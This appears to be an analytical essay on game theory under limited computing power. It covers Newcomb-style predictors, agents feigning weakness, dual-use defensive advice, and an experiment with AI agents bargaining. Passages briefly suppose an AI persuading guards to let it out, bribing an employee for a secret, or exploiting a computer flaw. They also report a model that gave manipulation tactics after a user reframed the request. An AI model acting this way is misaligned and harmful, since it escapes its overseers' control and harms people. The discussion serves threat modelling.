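Halpern and Pass model games in which any kind of computing can reduce a player's payoff. In one game, a player earns $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. A player whose payoff is unaffected by computing would always work out the answer, but any other player does better to decline once the number is large enough.

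They also apply this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players lose points for using memory and later rounds count for less. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the two extra points from defecting in round 100 are worth only about 0.012 points at the start. If remembering the round number loses a player at least that much, "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, is an equilibrium.

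If memory is free for only one player, the other still plays tit for tat, and the player with free memory cooperates until the last round and then defects. Without the discount for later rounds, the player with free memory would earn 302 points and the weaker player 292. If memory were free for both, each would get −300, which is 592 points less for the weaker player.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that if a theory can assign a penalty to any computation, it can "explain" any strategy by supposing that switching to another would be heavily penalised. They suggest an experiment in which players see a counter showing how many rounds remain. If people then played differently, that would suggest that keeping count had been a burden, but if nothing changed, that explanation would look much weaker.

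### Simulating a predictor, and committing first

In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment, a predictor puts $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. An agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take just the closed box.

LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* discusses Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows only how the agent reasons, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely. The agent runs the simulation, learns what is in the closed box, and takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation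 may reason that the prediction will match whatever it chooses, take only the closed box, and get $1 million.

The strong agent could also get the million if it committed beforehand to taking one box, whatever the simulation showed, and the predictor knew it would keep that commitment. It does worse because it can't ignore what it has calculated. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes formal versions in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so that each can in some sense predict the other. The agent takes one box in one version and both boxes in another, so being able to simulate a predictor isn't always a disadvantage.

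A weaker agent can also gain by committing first. Suppose two agents each claim a share of $100, and neither gets anything if the shares add up to more than that. One agent is a three-line program that always claims $90 and that nobody can change. An opponent clever enough to read the program can do no better than claim $10. An opponent that couldn't read it might have claimed $50, leaving both with nothing.

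Banks use commitment against robbers when they install a safe that nobody can open before morning, which makes threatening the staff pointless. Similarly, an AI gains nothing by persuading a guard who cannot let it out, so it would have to persuade whoever sets the lock.

### Slightly different or exactly equal

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) examines whether two AI agents with similar computing power would settle on stable strategies. Economists have proved that rational traders who start with the same beliefs won't trade on private information, because an offer to trade reveals too much about what the other side knows. Li and Deng leave out private information and look only at computing.

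At the start, each agent chooses an endless sequence of moves that must eventually repeat. Li and Deng measure an agent's computing power by the length of the repeating pattern, and at first they require each agent to use its full length. They call the outcome stable if the most that either agent could gain by changing its sequence shrinks to zero as both lengths grow.

They prove that two agents of almost equal power can reach a stable outcome in every two-player game if, from some point on, the lengths of their repeating patterns always differ at least slightly. If the lengths are exactly equal, some games have no stable outcome. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher repeats HT and the opponent repeats HTT. Over six rounds, every move in one pattern meets every move in the other once, and each agent wins three times. The matcher could win four times by always showing tails, a gain of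 only a sixth of a point per round, and longer patterns can make the possible gain even smaller. If the patterns are equally long, each move always meets the same opposing move. An agent that wins half of the rounds or fewer can then change all its losing moves and win every round. Its opponent can respond in the same way, so they never settle.

Li and Deng then allow agents to feign weakness by using shorter patterns than they could. Matching pennies now has no stable outcome, however much power either agent has. Suppose the agent with the longer pattern (or either one, if they are equal) wins a fraction *x* of the rounds. By switching to a pattern as long as its opponent's, it could win every round, a gain of 1 − *x* points per round. The opponent could reverse all its moves and win *x* of the rounds instead of 1 − *x*, a gain of 2*x* − 1. When *x* is two thirds, both gains are one third,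 and any other *x* makes one of them larger. So one of the agents can always gain at least a third of a point per round by changing its strategy.

Li and Deng call this constant changing "trade", though nobody exchanges anything. Their model has only two players, who can't react to each other's moves, and the result about feigned weakness covers a single game. The instability also depends on the agents being unable to choose their patterns at random. Ben-Porath's machines can, and two of equal size always have an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass had found a similar instability in rock-paper-scissors by penalizing random play more than a fixed choice. An AI that can generate random numbers with little computation can avoid the problem. The model also doesn't show the stronger agent winning because of its strength, since lengths of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 are different enough to allow a stable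 outcome.

### Advice that an attacker can also read

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI could find advice that helps only defenders. They start with an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help someone make a coworker unhappy, but described possible tactics when the user claimed to be the target. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss. Both know all the payoffs, but may not have enough computing power to find their best strategies. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read.

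Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night. A thief who finds door A unwatched takes $3,000, and a thief who finds door B unwatched takes $1,000. The guard's best strategy is to watch door A on a random three quarters of nights, because the average loss is then $750 whichever door the thief tries. If the AI publishes this, the thief can use it to calculate his own best strategy. He should try door A with the probability *q* that makes the guard's two options equally good:

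3,000*q* = 1,000(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/4

The guard or the thief could have worked all this out alone with two doors, but when each has a million options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in a best strategy. The guard's published strategy reveals this, so the thief only has to solve a set of linear equations.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that this works in almost all such games. Finding a best strategy from scratch probably requires many steps in sequence, so extra processors help little, whereas many processors can share the work of solving the equations. If the attacker can calculate at least as much as the defender, no AI can therefore meet all of these conditions:

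- It always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't find his.
- Both receive the same advice.

The theorem is less bad for defenders than it sounds, because a guard who follows the advice loses at most $750 a night on average, even if the thief has read it. Her strategy guarantees this limit, which is the minimax value. She does give up the chance that the thief would have made a mistake.

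Mattsson and colleagues also consider an AI that knows facts the players don't. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack, and the defender scores 2. The example then adds an AI that can publish proof of the defender's strength and always does what is best for her at that moment. When she is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and she scores 3. But the attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so a weak defender scores −10. Her average score falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit to staying silent.

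Developers can avoid the impossibility result by not giving everyone the same advice. They can vet users, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, or encrypt the advice so that only the defender can read it. The result also covers only a single move, while real attackers and defenders can learn from earlier rounds. It does not apply if the attacker has less computing power than the defender, but Mattsson and colleagues leave open whether limiting an attacker's access to computing would help.

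### Unequal AI models bargaining over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then bargained without further human help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

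In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that they got slightly worse prices. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Herley's assumption that people recognise harm when it happens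 may therefore fail when the harm is a slightly worse price.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and strangers might bargain harder. The experiment also compared two models that differ in more than computing power. To isolate the effect of computing power, researchers could give two copies of the same model different token budgets and see whether the copy with more tokens got better prices. It might not, because a buyer can't calculate the lowest price a seller would accept if nothing in the conversation reveals it.

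### When computing power decides

Matching pennies can also show when computing power is the limiting factor. Suppose a program generates its coins from a seed, and its opponent knows how the program does this and can test a billion seeds a second.

| Situation | What would help the opponent win more |
|---|---|
| 40-bit seed, 100 coins seen, next coin due in a minute | About 20 times as much computing power |
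| 40-bit seed, 100 coins seen, next coin due in an hour | Nothing, because it can already predict every coin |
| 40-bit seed, only 20 coins seen | More information, because about a million seeds still fit |
| 256-bit seed | A stolen copy of the seed |
| A fair physical coin | Luck, or a way to see the coin early |
| 40-bit seed, but the opponent had to fix all its moves before the first round | Permission to change its moves |
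| The opponent knows every coin but can't reach the table | A way to reach the table |

More computing power decides the outcome only in the top row. In that case, the opponent has enough information to work out the answer and could realistically get enough computing power to do so in time. Because the program keeps using the same seed, the answer is still useful when the opponent finds it, and the opponent is free to act on it. If the program picked a new seed after every 20 coins, the opponent would again have too little information, however fast its computers were.

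A search for flaws in published software can meet all these conditions, because the attacker can read the code that contains the flaws. The dispute over whether security is a spending contest is about how long further searching remains worthwhile. Persuading a guard is different, because an AI may not know what would persuade that particular person, and the guard may have no key.

An AI can sometimes use computing power to get other things it lacks. It might earn money to bribe an employee who knows the seed, or find a flaw in the computer that stores it. Anyone who claims that a lack of information is what limits the AI therefore needs to explain how the AI could get that information and what stops it from doing so.

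Researchers can test such a claim by changing one resource at a time. If doubling an attacker's computing power leaves its success rate unchanged, but an hour of access to the defender's records doubles it, then information is what limits the attacker within the range they tested. A much larger increase in computing power could still change the result, as it does for Ben-Porath's machines.
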